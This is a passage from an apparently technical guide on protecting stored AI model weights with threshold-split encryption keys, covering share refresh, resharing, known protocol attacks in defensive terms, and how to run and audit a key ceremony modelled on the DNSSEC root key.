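3³ · 4⁻³ · 3 = 16 modulo 23.

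This is the wrapping value, which opens the file key, and nobody has computed the private key.

If member 3 publishes a false value, such as 12 instead of 3, the combination gives 18 and the file key does not open. Everyone knows member 3's commitment, 12, which equals 2¹⁰, but the others do not know the exponent. They therefore cannot check directly whether the published value is 8 raised to the same power, so member 3 has to prove it. David Chaum and Torben Pedersen published a suitable proof in 1992, which extends the one used in PedPoP to two equations at once.

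Member 1, for example, has the commitment 12 and has published 3. It draws a random number, say 4, and publishes 2⁴ = 16 and 8⁴ = 2. A hash of all these values gives a challenge, say 6, and member 1 answers 4 + 6·10 = 64, or 9 modulo 11. Anyone can now check two equations modulo 23:

- 2⁹ = 16 · 12⁶ = 6
- 8⁹ = 2 · 3⁶ = 9

The same answer satisfies both only if the same exponent connects 2 with 12 and 8 with 3. A member who used two different exponents could pass for just one of the eleven possible challenges, and must publish the first two numbers before learning which challenge the hash will give. In a full-size group, the chance of cheating successfully is negligible. The other members discard any value without a valid proof and continue as long as k valid values remain.

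A member who fails to respond doesn't invalidate the other members' values either, because each value is independent of who else takes part. Suppose member 3 never responds and member 4 publishes 8⁵ = 16. The values from members 1 and 2 can still be used. The weights for members 1, 2 and 4 are 10, 9 and 4, and 3¹⁰ · 4⁹ · 16⁴ is again 16. A 6-of-9 group can therefore open a file without restarting, even if three members are silent or lying.

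Members should not make these values public, because anyone who has the encrypted files and six valid values can open the file key. Instead, each member encrypts their value and its proof for the one machine meant to receive the weights.

They also need to know which file they are opening. Suppose the members have agreed never to unlock the model whose stored number is 8. A dishonest requester multiplies 8 by 2 and submits 16 as the number for a harmless file. The members' values combine to 16⁵ = 6. The requester divides this by the public key, 9, and gets 16, the wrapping value for the forbidden model. In 1998, Victor Shoup and Rosario Gennaro designed a form of threshold encryption that prevents this. The computer that encrypts the file key adds a proof that it knows the exponent r, and ties the proof to a label such as the model's name. The dishonest requester cannot produce such a proof,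 because it knows that it added 1 to the exponent but not that the original exponent was 3. Custodians should insist on this feature, and their devices should check the proof and display the label.

### What happens after the file key is released

Once a machine has the file key, it can decrypt the weights, and anyone who controls the machine can copy them. The members cannot take the key back or find out how many copies exist. Refusing to take part in the next request does not affect copies already made.

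A file key is also much easier to smuggle out than the weights, since it may be only 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a slip of paper. A thief who already has the encrypted files needs only that key to decrypt them. After every unlocking, the developer should therefore encrypt the stored weights under a new file key and destroy the old encrypted copies. This protects against later thefts, but not against someone who copied the files earlier.

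One response is to release file keys only to attested hardware. The receiving computer uses confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a program and its data in protected memory that the computer's administrators can't reach. The processor creates a key pair inside that memory and signs a report containing the public key and a hash of the program. Each member's device checks that the report comes from a genuine processor and that the hash matches a program the members have approved. The device then encrypts its decryption value to the public key in the report, so the wrapping value, the file key and the weights appear only inside protected memory.

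This lets the quorum also decide what the machine does with the weights. The members can approve a program that answers questions with the model but has no function for exporting it. They now depend on the processor's manufacturer and on the program having no flaw that leaks the weights. A large model runs on many chips, so the protection has to cover all of them and the links between them. If every machine uses the same processor, one flaw in its design could expose the weights on any of them.

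Another response is to require a new approval each time a machine loads the model. The members can then count authorised loads and refuse future ones. A machine could still keep the file key and reload the model without approval, so this works best with attested hardware. It also becomes impractical for a widely used model. If 2,000 servers each restart once a week, the quorum receives about twelve requests an hour. Members would soon automate their approvals, and an intruder could send requests to the automated system.

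The split key is most useful for models that nobody is running, such as archived versions and models that a developer has decided to withhold. Their weights can stay encrypted for months or years, and requests to open them are rare enough that a quorum can meet properly for each one. The developer still has to delete every other copy, including intermediate versions saved during training. As with a dealer's key, the members cannot prove the deletion and can only check records and storage systems for signs of a remaining copy.

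For a model in daily use, custodians can reserve the split key for the stored master copy and rely on other controls for the running copies. They should not say that the quorum controls the running copies unless the machines are attested and the quorum's members approve the program they run.

### Which thefts a split key stops

RAND (2024) defines five security levels for model weights, based on which attackers a system is likely to stop. Level 2 is meant to stop professional but opportunistic hackers, and level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, and level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

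At level 2, RAND expects developers to keep keys in a key management system, but its threat model for that level leaves out insiders. At level 3, where insiders count as attackers, RAND adds multiparty authorisation for sensitive access to the weights, and at level 4 it adds confidential computing. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

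Developers have adopted part of this. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two-party authorisation among the security measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. The accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, specifies that the rule applies to access to model weights. Two-party authorisation is one of more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

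Two-party authorisation has the same aim as a split key but does not require one. A server can hold the whole key and release it after two people approve. An intruder who takes over that server, or an administrator who can change its rules, can then get the key without any approvals. With a split key, no server holds the whole key. But a server can enforce more flexible rules, such as releasing the key only during working hours, and a developer can introduce it without asking outsiders to hold part of the key.

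Anthropic also limits the bandwidth out of the environments that hold the weights, which addresses a threat that splitting a key cannot. At ten megabits a second, for example, two terabytes would take more than 18 days to leave, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit does nothing to stop the theft of a 32-byte file key, which splitting the key protects against.

The table lists the main routes to a model and the effect of a 6-of-9 wrapping key on each. It assumes that the key was generated without a dealer and that the members' devices do not share a weakness.

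| Route to the weights | Effect of a 6-of-9 wrapping key |
|---|---|
| Stealing encrypted files or a backup | Stops the thief from reading them, unless a file key has leaked |
| Bribing or hacking up to five members | Stops the theft |
| Taking over the developer's key server | Stops the theft, because the server holds no whole key |
| Breaking into a machine that is running the model | None |
| An employee copying weights after an approved unlocking | None, though a record shows who approved it |
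| Finding an unencrypted copy left over from training | None |
| Training an imitation on the model's answers | None |
| Hacking or coercing six members | None |

RAND warns that extra protection on one route of attack does not make up for a gap in another. A thief who finds a less secure copy of the weights can ignore the encrypted archive, however well the developer guards it. This is a reason to find and remove stray copies before splitting the key.

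RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to weights, and some wanted to cut the number to the low tens. If the key is split, no one can unlock the stored weights alone. Splitting it does not change how many people can reach the weights on a running machine, and they may well be most of the staff with access.

The last row of the table matters most when the attacker is a state. RAND points out that capable states may have dozens of undisclosed software flaws available at a time. A state could therefore use the same flaw to compromise six officials who have ordinary phones and laptops. Members who expect an intelligence service to target them need dedicated devices, preferably ones that never connect to a network.

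Even then, a split key provides only one of the four layers that RAND considers necessary at level 4, or of the eight at level 5. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable. For models in use, it recommended developing devices that hold the weights and only answer queries, like hardware security modules for models. If these become available, members could send their decryption values directly to the device, and an approved unlocking would no longer put the weights on a general-purpose computer.

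Outsiders have few ways to check a particular developer's progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in April 2026, omits some details to avoid informing attackers about the company's current protections. All of Anthropic's full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the complete version. The omissions are reasonable, but a government or partner that relies on split custody needs more than the public version. It should ask to see, under confidentiality, where unencrypted weights exist, which machines can receive a file key, and whether any person or server can open the weights without the quorum.

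## Replacing officials and renewing shares

Shares become less safe as they age. Officials leave office with their devices or with copies they have forgotten about, and other devices break or disappear. If the shares never change, a thief can also collect the five needed for a 5-of-9 key by stealing one every year or two.

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance each year of copying any given share, and the thefts are independent. Over ten years, the thief's chance of collecting five of the nine shares is about 27%. If the members replace all the shares every year, the thief needs five from the same year, and the ten-year chance falls to about one in 3,000.

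*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) showed how members can replace their shares without changing the key. In the paper's example, a secret has to last five years and the members renew its shares weekly, so an attacker has one week instead of five years to collect a quorum.

### Adding shares of zero

The method, called proactive refresh, resembles Joint-Feldman, but every member deals shares of zero instead of a random number:

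1. Each member draws a random polynomial of degree at most k − 1 whose constant term is zero, and broadcasts a commitment to each of the other coefficients.
2. It privately sends every member the polynomial's value at that member's position.
3. Members check what they received and settle any complaints.
4. Each member adds the values from all dealers who passed the checks to its old share. It then erases the old share and those values.

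The table shows a refresh of the toy 3-of-5 key, modulo 11.

| Dealer | Polynomial | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2X + 3X² | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 7X + X² | 8 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | X + 9X² | 10 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 10X + 6X² | 5 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6X + 8X² | 3 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 4X + 5X² | 9 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Old share | 5 + 3X + 2X² | 10 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
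| New share | 5 + 7X + 7X² | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Members 1, 2 and 3 now recover 3·8 − 3·3 + 1 = 16, which is still 5 modulo 11.

A thief who copied the old shares of members 1 and 2 and then steals member 3's new share would compute 3·10 − 3·8 + 1 = 7, which is the wrong key. To correct it, the thief would have to subtract 2, the total that member 3 added to its old share. The thief doesn't know that total, which could have been any number from 0 to 10, so every key remains possible. One honest dealer is enough to make the total unpredictable.

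### Checking that the key has not changed

A dishonest dealer could change the key by sharing 1 instead of 0. The commitments prevent this because dealers publish none for the constant term, so members check their shares as if that term were 0. Dealer 1 publishes 2² = 4 and 2³ = 8 modulo 23. Member 2, who received 5, checks that 2⁵ equals 4² · 8⁴, and both are 9 modulo 23. If dealer 1 had added a constant of 1, member 2 would have received 6, and the check would have failed because 2⁶ is 18, not 9.

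The members multiply each old commitment by the new commitments for the same coefficient. The old commitments were 9, 8 and 4, and the refreshed ones are 9, 13 and 13. The first commitment, 9, is the public key, which the refresh does not change. Anyone who has the broadcast messages can repeat this calculation.

Members also have to count the commitments, since an extra one raises the quorum. According to Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024), adding a commitment can make the key unusable and unrecoverable in most resharing schemes based on Feldman's VSS. This attack does more harm during resharing than during key generation, because the group may already be using the key and its members erase their old shares.

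Herzberg and colleagues settle complaints in public. Dealers broadcast the encrypted values, and an accused dealer reveals the disputed value and the random numbers used to encrypt it, so everyone can repeat the encryption and see who lied. All honest members therefore identify the same cheats and exclude their contributions. Excluding a contribution can influence the key in Joint-Feldman, but not here, because every valid contribution adds zero to the key.

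The protocol assumes a broadcast channel, synchronised clocks and an honest majority in every period, so the proof does not cover a 6-of-9 group with five corrupted members.

An attacker who controls a device during a refresh sees both the old share and the new one, so Herzberg and colleagues count that member as corrupted in both periods. An attacker who has left the device can still update a stolen share if they copied the key that decrypts member 3's messages, because they can read the values sent to member 3 during the refresh. Members therefore have to replace their communication keys before each refresh, and each member signs its new public key with its old signing key. If an attacker uses a stolen signing key to announce a different public key, everyone sees two valid announcements from one member and knows that someone has broken into that device.

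### Restoring one lost share

Refreshing shares does not restore lost ones. If members of a 5-of-9 group lose five shares over the years, the remaining four cannot use the key. The group therefore needs to identify and replace lost shares while at least five remain.

Some losses are hard to notice, such as a fault that changes a number on a device nobody has used for a year. In the protocol by Herzberg and colleagues, every member broadcasts its list of commitments to all the shares before a refresh. The members adopt the majority's list, and any member whose own entry differs from it needs a new share. Custodians can also ask each member to prove, using the kind of proof in PedPoP, that it knows the share behind its commitment.

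Suppose member 5's device breaks after the toy refresh. If members 1, 2 and 3 sent it their shares, member 5 could compute the whole key, so they first mask the shares by adding the values of random polynomials that equal zero at position 5. Each of the three deals one polynomial, and the sum might be 7 + 4X + 2X². Its values at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 4, so the members send 8 + 2 = 10, 3 + 1 = 4 and 1 + 4 = 5.

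Member 5 works out where the polynomial through these three points passes at position 5. The weights for that position are 3, −8 and 6, and

3·10 − 8·4 + 6·5 = 28 = 6 modulo 11.

This is the lost share, and member 5 can check it against the public commitment, 2⁶ = 18. If member 5 tries to compute the key from the same three numbers, it gets 1 instead of 5, because the random polynomial is not zero at position 0. The helpers don't learn member 5's share either.

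The same procedure can give a departed official's share to a successor. The group then has to refresh the shares, because the departed official may still have a copy. It also has to refresh them after a theft. The group should check in person the identity of anyone who asks for a replacement share, since an impostor who claims to have lost a device would receive a working one.

Recovery needs k members with good shares, so it could not have rescued the IACR election under its 3-of-3 rule.

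### Backups that outlive a refresh

Relying on other members to restore a lost share fails if an accident, such as a faulty update to five identical devices, destroys too many shares at once. Backups protect against that, but they can undermine a refresh.

The simplest backup is a copy of the share in a safe. After a refresh, the copy no longer works as a backup, but anyone who combines it with k − 1 other old shares can still reconstruct the key. Members must therefore replace every copy at each refresh and destroy the old one.

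In ChillDKG, a member backs up one secret seed, which can restore the member's shares from any number of key-generation runs. Restoring them also requires recovery data, which contains the record of the run and the success certificate and is the same for all members. Ruffing and Nick note that someone who loses this data can get it from any cooperative member, the coordinator or an untrusted backup provider. Nick and colleagues point out that many other protocols require members to keep secure backups of secrets they received from others.

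The recovery data does not reveal any shares, but Jonas Nick acknowledged in the discussion of Ruffing's 2024 announcement that it does reveal the members' long-term public keys and the group's public key. He suggested encrypting the data with a key derived from the seed, so that members still have only one secret to back up.

This design suits a signing key that the group replaces rather than refreshes. After a refresh, a seed would restore only the original share. Erasing the original share would achieve little while the seed existed, because anyone with k seeds and the recovery data could recompute the original shares and then the key.

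| Backup | After a refresh | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| None; other members restore the share | Nothing to replace | Fewer than k members still have good shares |
| Copy of the current share | Destroy and replace every copy | Someone forgets an old copy |
| ChillDKG seed and recovery data | Restores only the original share | k surviving seeds reveal the key |

For a wrapping key whose shares are refreshed, members can use share recovery and also keep a sealed copy of each current share. They would bring the old copies to each refresh and destroy them together.

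### Moving the key to a new group

A refresh keeps the same quorum and positions. To change either, or to replace several officials at once, the group can reshare the key. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) describes how to do this for a service that computes a secret-keyed function without seeing its users' inputs, but the steps for handing over the key do not depend on that use.

Members of an old quorum multiply their shares by their usual weights to get numbers that add up to the key. Each member then deals its number to the new group by VSS, using a polynomial of the degree the new quorum requires. Suppose members 1, 2 and 3, who hold 8, 3 and 1, want to pass the toy key to a 2-of-3 group. Modulo 11, their weighted shares are 3·8 = 2, −3·3 = 2 and 1·1 = 1.

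| Old member | Line | To new member 1 | To new member 2 | To new member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 4X | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 + 9X | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 + 3X | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| New share | 5 + 5X | 10 | 4 | 9 |

New members 1 and 2 can recover the key from their shares, 10 and 4, by computing 2·10 − 4 = 16 ≡ 5 (mod 11). The old members never learn the new shares, and nobody assembles the key during the handover.

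VSS shows that each dealing is consistent, but an old member could still deal consistent shares of the wrong number. Sharma and Srivastava therefore require a proof that links each dealing to the dealer's old share. With Feldman's commitments, anyone can check the link directly. Old member 1's share has the commitment 2⁸ = 3, and its weight is 3, so the first commitment of its new dealing must be 3³ = 4. The first commitments of all three dealings are 4, 4 and 2, and their product is the public key, 9.

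*Giskard* (2026), a protocol for combining model updates in decentralised machine learning, relies on error correction instead. The old members deal their unweighted shares, and the recipients apply the weights. This works only if fewer than a quarter of the members are corrupted. A group of nine could therefore tolerate at most two corrupted members and would have a quorum of only three, so commitments suit custodians better.

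### Old shares and the case for a new key

Refreshing and resharing leave the private key unchanged, so anyone who collects k shares from the same earlier period can still reconstruct it. A departed official's old share is harmless only if fewer than k shares from that period still exist, including in backups. Nobody can prove that a share no longer exists, for the same reason that nobody can prove a dealer kept no copy.

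If a 5-of-9 group replaces all its officials over ten years, any five of the original nine who kept their shares can still unlock the weights without the help or knowledge of any current member. Each refresh also leaves behind another complete set of old shares. Resharing to raise the quorum from five to six has the same weakness, because five old shares still work.

The alternative is to generate a new key. For signing, this makes the old shares useless once the group has published the new public key and users' software no longer accepts the old one.

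To replace a wrapping key, a quorum decrypts each file key with the old key, and a machine the members trust encrypts it again under the new one. Sharma and Srivastava prefer resharing partly because encrypting a large database again takes a lot of work, but using two layers of keys avoids most of that work. A developer with 1,000 archived models needs 1,000 small decryptions and can leave the encrypted weights as they are.

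After re-wrapping alone, someone who has k old shares and an old copy of a wrapped file key can still open the weights, because the file key itself has not changed. The developer therefore also has to change the file keys and destroy the old files, as after an unlocking. Even this does not protect copies that a thief already has.

| Event | Signing key | Wrapping key |
|---|---|---|
| One official leaves | Restore the share for a successor, then refresh | Restore the share for a successor, then refresh |
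| A thief steals one device | Restore the share and refresh at once | Restore the share and refresh at once |
| k shares from one period may have leaked | Make a new key and withdraw the old one | Make a new key, encrypt the weights again and destroy old files |
| The group wants a higher quorum | Make a new key | Reshare, or make a new key if k old shares may survive |

Refreshing the shares yearly is a sensible minimum for a wrapping key. Replacing a signing key each year gives better protection than refreshing its shares, if users' software can easily accept the new key.

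### When only some members finish

A refresh can destroy a working key. *Attacking Threshold Wallets* (Aumasson and Shlomovits, 2021) describes an attack called "forget-and-forgive" on a software library for digital-currency wallets. In the library's resharing protocol, members who received valid values overwrote their old shares, while members who received invalid values stopped and kept theirs. An attacker could send valid values to some members and invalid ones to the rest, leaving the group with a mix of old and new shares.

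In the toy refresh, suppose member 5 does this. Members 1 and 2 finish and hold the new shares 8 and 3, while members 3 and 4 keep the old shares 10 and 5. Neither pair can use the key alone, and mixing their shares gives a wrong answer. Member 5 can complete a quorum with members 1 and 2 using its new share, 6, or with members 3 and 4 using its old share, 4. It can therefore demand payment for its help or destroy the key by erasing both shares.

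A single dishonest member can carry out the attack. Aumasson and Shlomovits add that, in some cases, so can someone who is only able to corrupt messages on the network. The library's developers added a final round in which members of the new group confirm success to everyone, and nobody saves a new share until all the confirmations arrive.

That repair can fail in the same way. Kudelski Security's *Audit of ING's Threshold ECDSA Library* (2021) considers a 3-of-4 group that adds a fifth member. The newcomer confirms success to two of the others and reports failure to the other two. The first pair then discards its old shares and the second pair discards its new ones, so neither pair can act without the newcomer. The Dutch bank ING had implemented the repair correctly, but the repair assumes a broadcast channel, which many real networks do not have.

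As after key generation, members need to agree on the outcome before anyone erases anything. *PIVOT* divides the switch into four stages. A leader proposes a signed record of the new commitments, and members who have checked it announce that they are ready. After k matching announcements they commit, and after k commitments they start using the new shares. They use the old shares until then and erase them only after the switch. Each request includes its period, so nobody combines old and new shares by mistake.

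Waiting for k announcements is not enough, because some could come from dishonest members. Sharma and Srivastava can rely on k because they assume reliable broadcast and settle complaints about false values first. A group without those safeguards should wait until all n members have signed the same record. A member can then delay the refresh by withholding a signature, but the old shares still work. If the refresh was meant to shut out a thief or a departed official, the group should set a deadline for the refresh and make a new key if it is missed.

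Slow networks can also split the group, because a member whose messages arrive late may miss the refresh and keep an obsolete share. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, describes a refresh without deadlines that withstands some delaying attacks that defeat synchronous versions. A suitable protocol must guarantee that once one honest member accepts a usable share, every honest member eventually gets a share consistent with it. Bruneau-Queyreix and colleagues call this property sharing completion.

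### What to ask a supplier

In NIST's 2026 call, Brandão and Peralta do not require schemes to include recovery mechanisms, such as a way to refresh shares, but designers must discuss how they could add them to handle a mobile adversary. They suggest discussing whether resharing can deal with shares that leaked in the past, and whether it needs a quorum's agreement at the start or end. They are also particularly interested in identifiable abort, since a group has to know which member to replace.

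For lattice keys, refreshing shares is easier than generating the key, because adding shares of zero leaves the key's small coefficients unchanged. Kao outlines a three-step refresh for ML-DSA but includes no check that the members dealt shares of zero. Without that check, one cheating member could change the key.

Researchers are still developing new ways to refresh shares. *Efficient Non-Interactive Key Refresh with Multiple Independent Refreshers for Threshold Cryptography* (Lambić, 2026) proposes one for systems that refresh often or continuously. Custodians who refresh once a year need speed less than they need a protocol that other experts have examined. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel found attacks on earlier published schemes for verifiable refresh and had to modify the schemes.

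Officials should ask a supplier for a specification and security proof of the share refresh as well as of key generation. They should also ask to see a test in which one member sends false values to half the group and another member's device loses power just before it saves its new share. Every quorum of honest members should still be able to use the key afterwards, though the second member's share may have to be restored first.

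## Running the ceremony and auditing it

Even with a sound protocol, a key can be useless or stolen if a device runs the wrong software or an impostor takes a member's place. To reduce these risks, members hold a key ceremony, a meeting where they follow a written script in front of witnesses and keep a record for others to check.

### How officials guard the DNSSEC root key

The best-documented precedent is the root key of DNSSEC, the system of signatures that lets computers detect altered domain name records. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) is responsible for this key and, according to its *Key Signing Ceremonies*, usually holds four ceremonies a year, each typically to sign the working keys for a three-month period.

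The root key is stored in hardware security modules, which staff keep in safes. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people to activate one:

- a ceremony administrator and an internal witness, who enter the safe room together
- two safe controllers, one for the safe with the module and one for the safe with the credentials that activate it
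- three of seven crypto officers, each with a physical key to a deposit box of credentials.

IANA chose these combinations so that, if 5% of such people were dishonest, the chance of a colluding group would be below one in a million. By a similar calculation, a group of nine would have at least five dishonest members about once in 30,000 cases. Both figures assume that people become dishonest independently of one another. A 5-of-9 group can reduce the risk of collusion by locking the members' devices in guarded safes, so that corrupt members also need a guard's help.

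One module generates the whole root key, and staff restore an encrypted backup of it onto the others, so every working module contains a complete copy. The crypto officers hold no shares of this key, and the locks and modules enforce their quorum. A second key encrypts the backups. Seven other people each hold a share of this second key, and five of them must take part to reconstruct it. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), a module creates the second key whole and then splits it, so the module acts as a trusted dealer.

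Anyone who defeats the protection on one of IANA's modules can obtain the root key without corrupting an officer. After distributed key generation, a thief who breaks into one member's device gets only one share. IANA's arrangement is simpler, however, because a module signs in the ordinary way and the officers' credentials only unlock it.

IANA's procedures also produce evidence that people followed the rules. Staff check the serial numbers of a new module and its tamper-evident bag against earlier records, and they announce a new key's hash to the witnesses. The crypto officers and backup shareholders come from the internet's technical community, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* excludes anyone directly affiliated with the organisations that run the root key or the root zone. One representative explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that outside oversight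 helps build and maintain public trust. IANA publishes the ceremony scripts, audit logs, photographs and independent audit reports in *DNSSEC Information*.

Four ceremonies a year also give IANA's staff regular practice. A group that creates one wrapping key and keeps it for years doesn't get that practice, so its members should rehearse the whole ceremony with a disposable key before creating the real one.

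### The order of the ceremony

The following procedure creates a 5-of-9 wrapping key. It assumes that the members meet in one room and use the 1999 repair of Joint-Feldman.

1. Enrol the members and verify their identity keys.
2. Fix n, k, the protocol and the software version in writing.
3. Test the broadcast channel.
4. Run key generation.
5. Compare the transcripts.
6. Have every member confirm the same public key.
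7. Decrypt a test file with several different quorums.
8. Encrypt the weights, check that they open, and delete other copies.

For a signing key, the members make trial signatures in step 7 and announce the public key in step 8.

### Enrolling the members

Each member's device creates a long-term identity key pair for signing messages and receiving encrypted values. An official should bring the device in person and show a passport or similar document, as IANA requires of people in its trusted roles.

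If the members skip this check, an administrator who collects the nine public keys could replace five of them with keys the administrator controls. The other four members' devices would then send the administrator enough values to reconstruct the group's key. The run could still appear to succeed. The five members whose keys were replaced would discover the fraud only when they compared keys with the others or found that their shares did not work.

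ChillDKG, by Ruffing and Nick, shortens this comparison by hashing the ordered list of identity keys together with the quorum. If all members see the same hash, they agree on who is taking part and how many must sign. They have to compare the hashes directly with one another, as with a dealer's commitments.

Each member also needs a different position on the polynomial, from 1 to 9. Trail of Bits' *Disclosing Shamir's Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* (2021) describes how an attacker could use a maliciously chosen member number to steal other users' secret keys or crash their machines. The flaws affected a threshold-signing library from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and most of the library's active forks.

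Exponents in the toy group work modulo 11, so position 11 is the same as position 0. A member who registers as number 11 receives the value of every dealer's polynomial at 0, which is that dealer's secret contribution, and can add the contributions to get the private key. Numbers 3 and 14 are also the same position. A quorum with both would have to divide by zero to compute its weights, which could crash the program. Rejecting only the number 0 prevents neither problem, so the custody group should assign the positions itself and have every device reject any others.

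### Fixing the settings and the software

The members write down the group size n, the quorum k, the protocol, the software version and a label for the run, and sign the document. The software might not do this for them. For example, *Distributed Key Generation*, a guide to the Zcash Foundation's FROST library, makes each application responsible for getting members to agree on n and k.

Devices with different quorums may reject one another's messages or, if they lack that check, produce a key that the agreed quorum cannot use. Raising the quorum to six on the day can be worse, because the 1999 repair then no longer protects against the attack in which too few honest members remain to determine a dealer's contribution. Sigma Prime describes a form of this attack that was first discovered in Drand, a network that produces public random numbers. A successful run may show no sign of the attack,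 so the witnesses should stop a ceremony whose settings differ from the signed document.

Members then check that each device runs the intended program. A participant in a 2016 DNSSEC root key ceremony described in an Internet Society article how they took away one of the software discs and computed its hash, which matched the one on record from the seventh ceremony. For a 5-of-9 key, several members' technicians should independently compute the program's hash. If the group uses more than one program to avoid a shared flaw, it needs a hash for each.

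If nobody checks the software on each device, one device may run an old version that omits a security test, or a modified version that sends the device's share to a thief. The old version might cause a visible error, but the modified one could behave normally throughout the ceremony.

The group also needs a review of the exact version it will run, because a matching hash does not show that the program is sound. Trail of Bits' *Silence Laboratories Silent Shard* (2024) lists 15 issues in one product, whose key generation did not enforce the checks on polynomial length or zero-knowledge proofs. Trail of Bits' *DV Labs Charon Pedersen DKG* (2026) lists nine issues in another, including missing quorum checks and reused nonces that let an attacker replay old messages. Officials should ask which findings the supplier has fixed and whether the reviewers checked the fixes.

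### Testing the broadcast channel

Programmers can misread "reliable broadcast" as guaranteed delivery. Nick and Ruffing got the same misreading from the ChatGPT models they tested. A system that resends lost messages may still let a dishonest sender send different messages to different members.

The documentation for *frost-core 3.0.0*, a FROST software library, requires a secure broadcast channel, but this may not be enough guidance. Nick and colleagues write that engineers often do not learn exactly which kind of agreement a protocol needs.

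The rehearsal should therefore include a test in which one device sends one message to four members and a different message to the other four. A correct system either delivers the same message to all eight or makes all eight reject the broadcast. The group should repeat the test with a device that stops halfway through sending. If the members broadcast by projecting messages onto a screen, each must check that their device has processed the message shown there.

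If a group tests only whether messages arrive, a dealer may still be able to give its members mismatched shares by sending them different commitments. The members will find the mismatch in step 5 if they compare transcripts properly. Otherwise, they will find it when a quorum fails to open a file, which could be years later.

### Key generation and the longer polynomial

During the run, witnesses record when each round starts and ends, who misses a deadline, and every complaint and answer. Without this record, the members may not be able to tell later whether a disqualified dealer cheated or just lost its connection.

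The software also has to count the commitments from each dealer. Trail of Bits noticed the importance of this check while reviewing Chainflip's FROST software, which included it. The firm then looked at other implementations of Pedersen's DKG and found ten that let one participant raise the quorum undetected. They included the Zcash Foundation's library and the FROST reference implementation maintained by Komlo. Of the first seven maintainers to respond, four said they had fixed the flaw or planned to.

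An extra term can even raise the quorum beyond the size of the group. Suppose that member 5 in the toy 3-of-5 group adds the term X⁵ to its polynomial and publishes six commitments instead of three. The combined polynomial becomes

5 + 3X + 2X² + X⁵ modulo 11.

The members' shares are now 0, 7, 0, 6 and 5. Each share still passes Feldman's check, but determining this polynomial takes six points, and the group has only five members. Members 1, 2 and 3 recover 1 instead of 5, and even all five together recover 4. Member 5 knows which term it added, so it could offer to repair the key for a price.

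In a 5-of-9 ceremony, the software must reject any dealer who does not publish exactly five commitments. With the 1999 repair, this rule applies to the masked commitments and again to the later Feldman commitments.

If the software omits this check, key generation appears to succeed, but the first attempt to use the key fails. Trail of Bits warns that some programs might then blame honest members for the failure. Chainflip's software also checked that the highest-degree coefficients did not add up to zero, because a zero sum would lower the quorum. A zero sum is extremely unlikely in a full-size cryptographic group, but an auditor can check for it using the published commitments.

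### Comparing the transcripts

The transcript is the public record of the run. It should contain the signed settings, the identity keys, every broadcast message in order, all complaints and answers, the public key, and the commitments to the shares. It should omit the values that members sent one another privately, except those that complaints made public.

Each device hashes its own copy of the ceremony record, and each member reads the result aloud so that the group can compare them. IANA uses a similar method for the requests that its modules sign. A representative of the requesting organisation, whom the participants know, can read the request's hash in person or over a speakerphone. If the members skip this comparison, they may not notice that two devices recorded different commitments or different lists of disqualified dealers. Some quorums would then fail when they tried to use the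 key.

The members next sign the transcript, as they do for ChillDKG's success certificate. The signatures have to cover the whole transcript, which even specialists can get wrong. ChillDKG's first draft was published in July 2024, and that December Ruffing announced a revision to fix a vulnerability in which the certificate's signature did not cover the entire message.

Anyone can alter the unsigned part of a record without invalidating the signatures on the rest. For example, if the signatures did not cover the quorum, someone could change "5" to "6" and claim that all nine members had approved the altered record. A supplier can test for this flaw by changing one byte in each field of a transcript and checking that every change makes signature verification fail.

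### Confirming the public key

Two devices can receive identical messages and still compute different keys if one program has a bug. Each member therefore reads the public key's hash from their own device and signs a statement that they have saved a valid share of that key.

The developer should take the public key from these signed statements. If the key arrives in an unsigned email, an attacker could substitute their own, and the developer would encrypt the weights so that only the attacker could open them. Step 7 would reveal the substitution if the developer encrypts the test file with the same copy of the key that it will use for the weights.

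The group wants all nine confirmations, but a member who refuses without cause should not gain the veto that the protocol was chosen to prevent. If the member's device has failed, the others can help restore its share before continuing. If the device works and the member still refuses, the group can count that member as one of the four faulty members it can tolerate. At least five of the other eight are then honest, so eight confirmations are enough.

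### Trying the key before relying on it

The members now switch their devices off and on again, because a share held only in temporary memory would otherwise pass the decryption test. The developer then encrypts a file of random data with the program it will use for the weights, and the members decrypt it.

The test must show that five shares are enough to open the file. If a cheating dealer has raised the quorum to six, a test that combines all nine shares can succeed even though no group of five can open the file. Members 1 to 4 therefore combine their shares with that of each of the other five members in turn, as in the tests of a dealer's shares. If all five combinations work, any of the 126 possible quorums will too.

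For decryption, each member has to respond only once, and a computer can combine the nine responses in as many ways as the witnesses want. With a FROST signing key, the members must run a separate session for each of the five combinations.

The pattern of failures helps to locate the fault. If only the combination with member 7 fails, that member's share or device is probably at fault. If every combination fails, the likely causes include a raised quorum, a wrong public key or an error in the encryption program. A group that skips the trial may not discover a fault until it needs the model. IANA runs a similar test when it prepares a new module, which must sign a duplicate of a real request before entering service.

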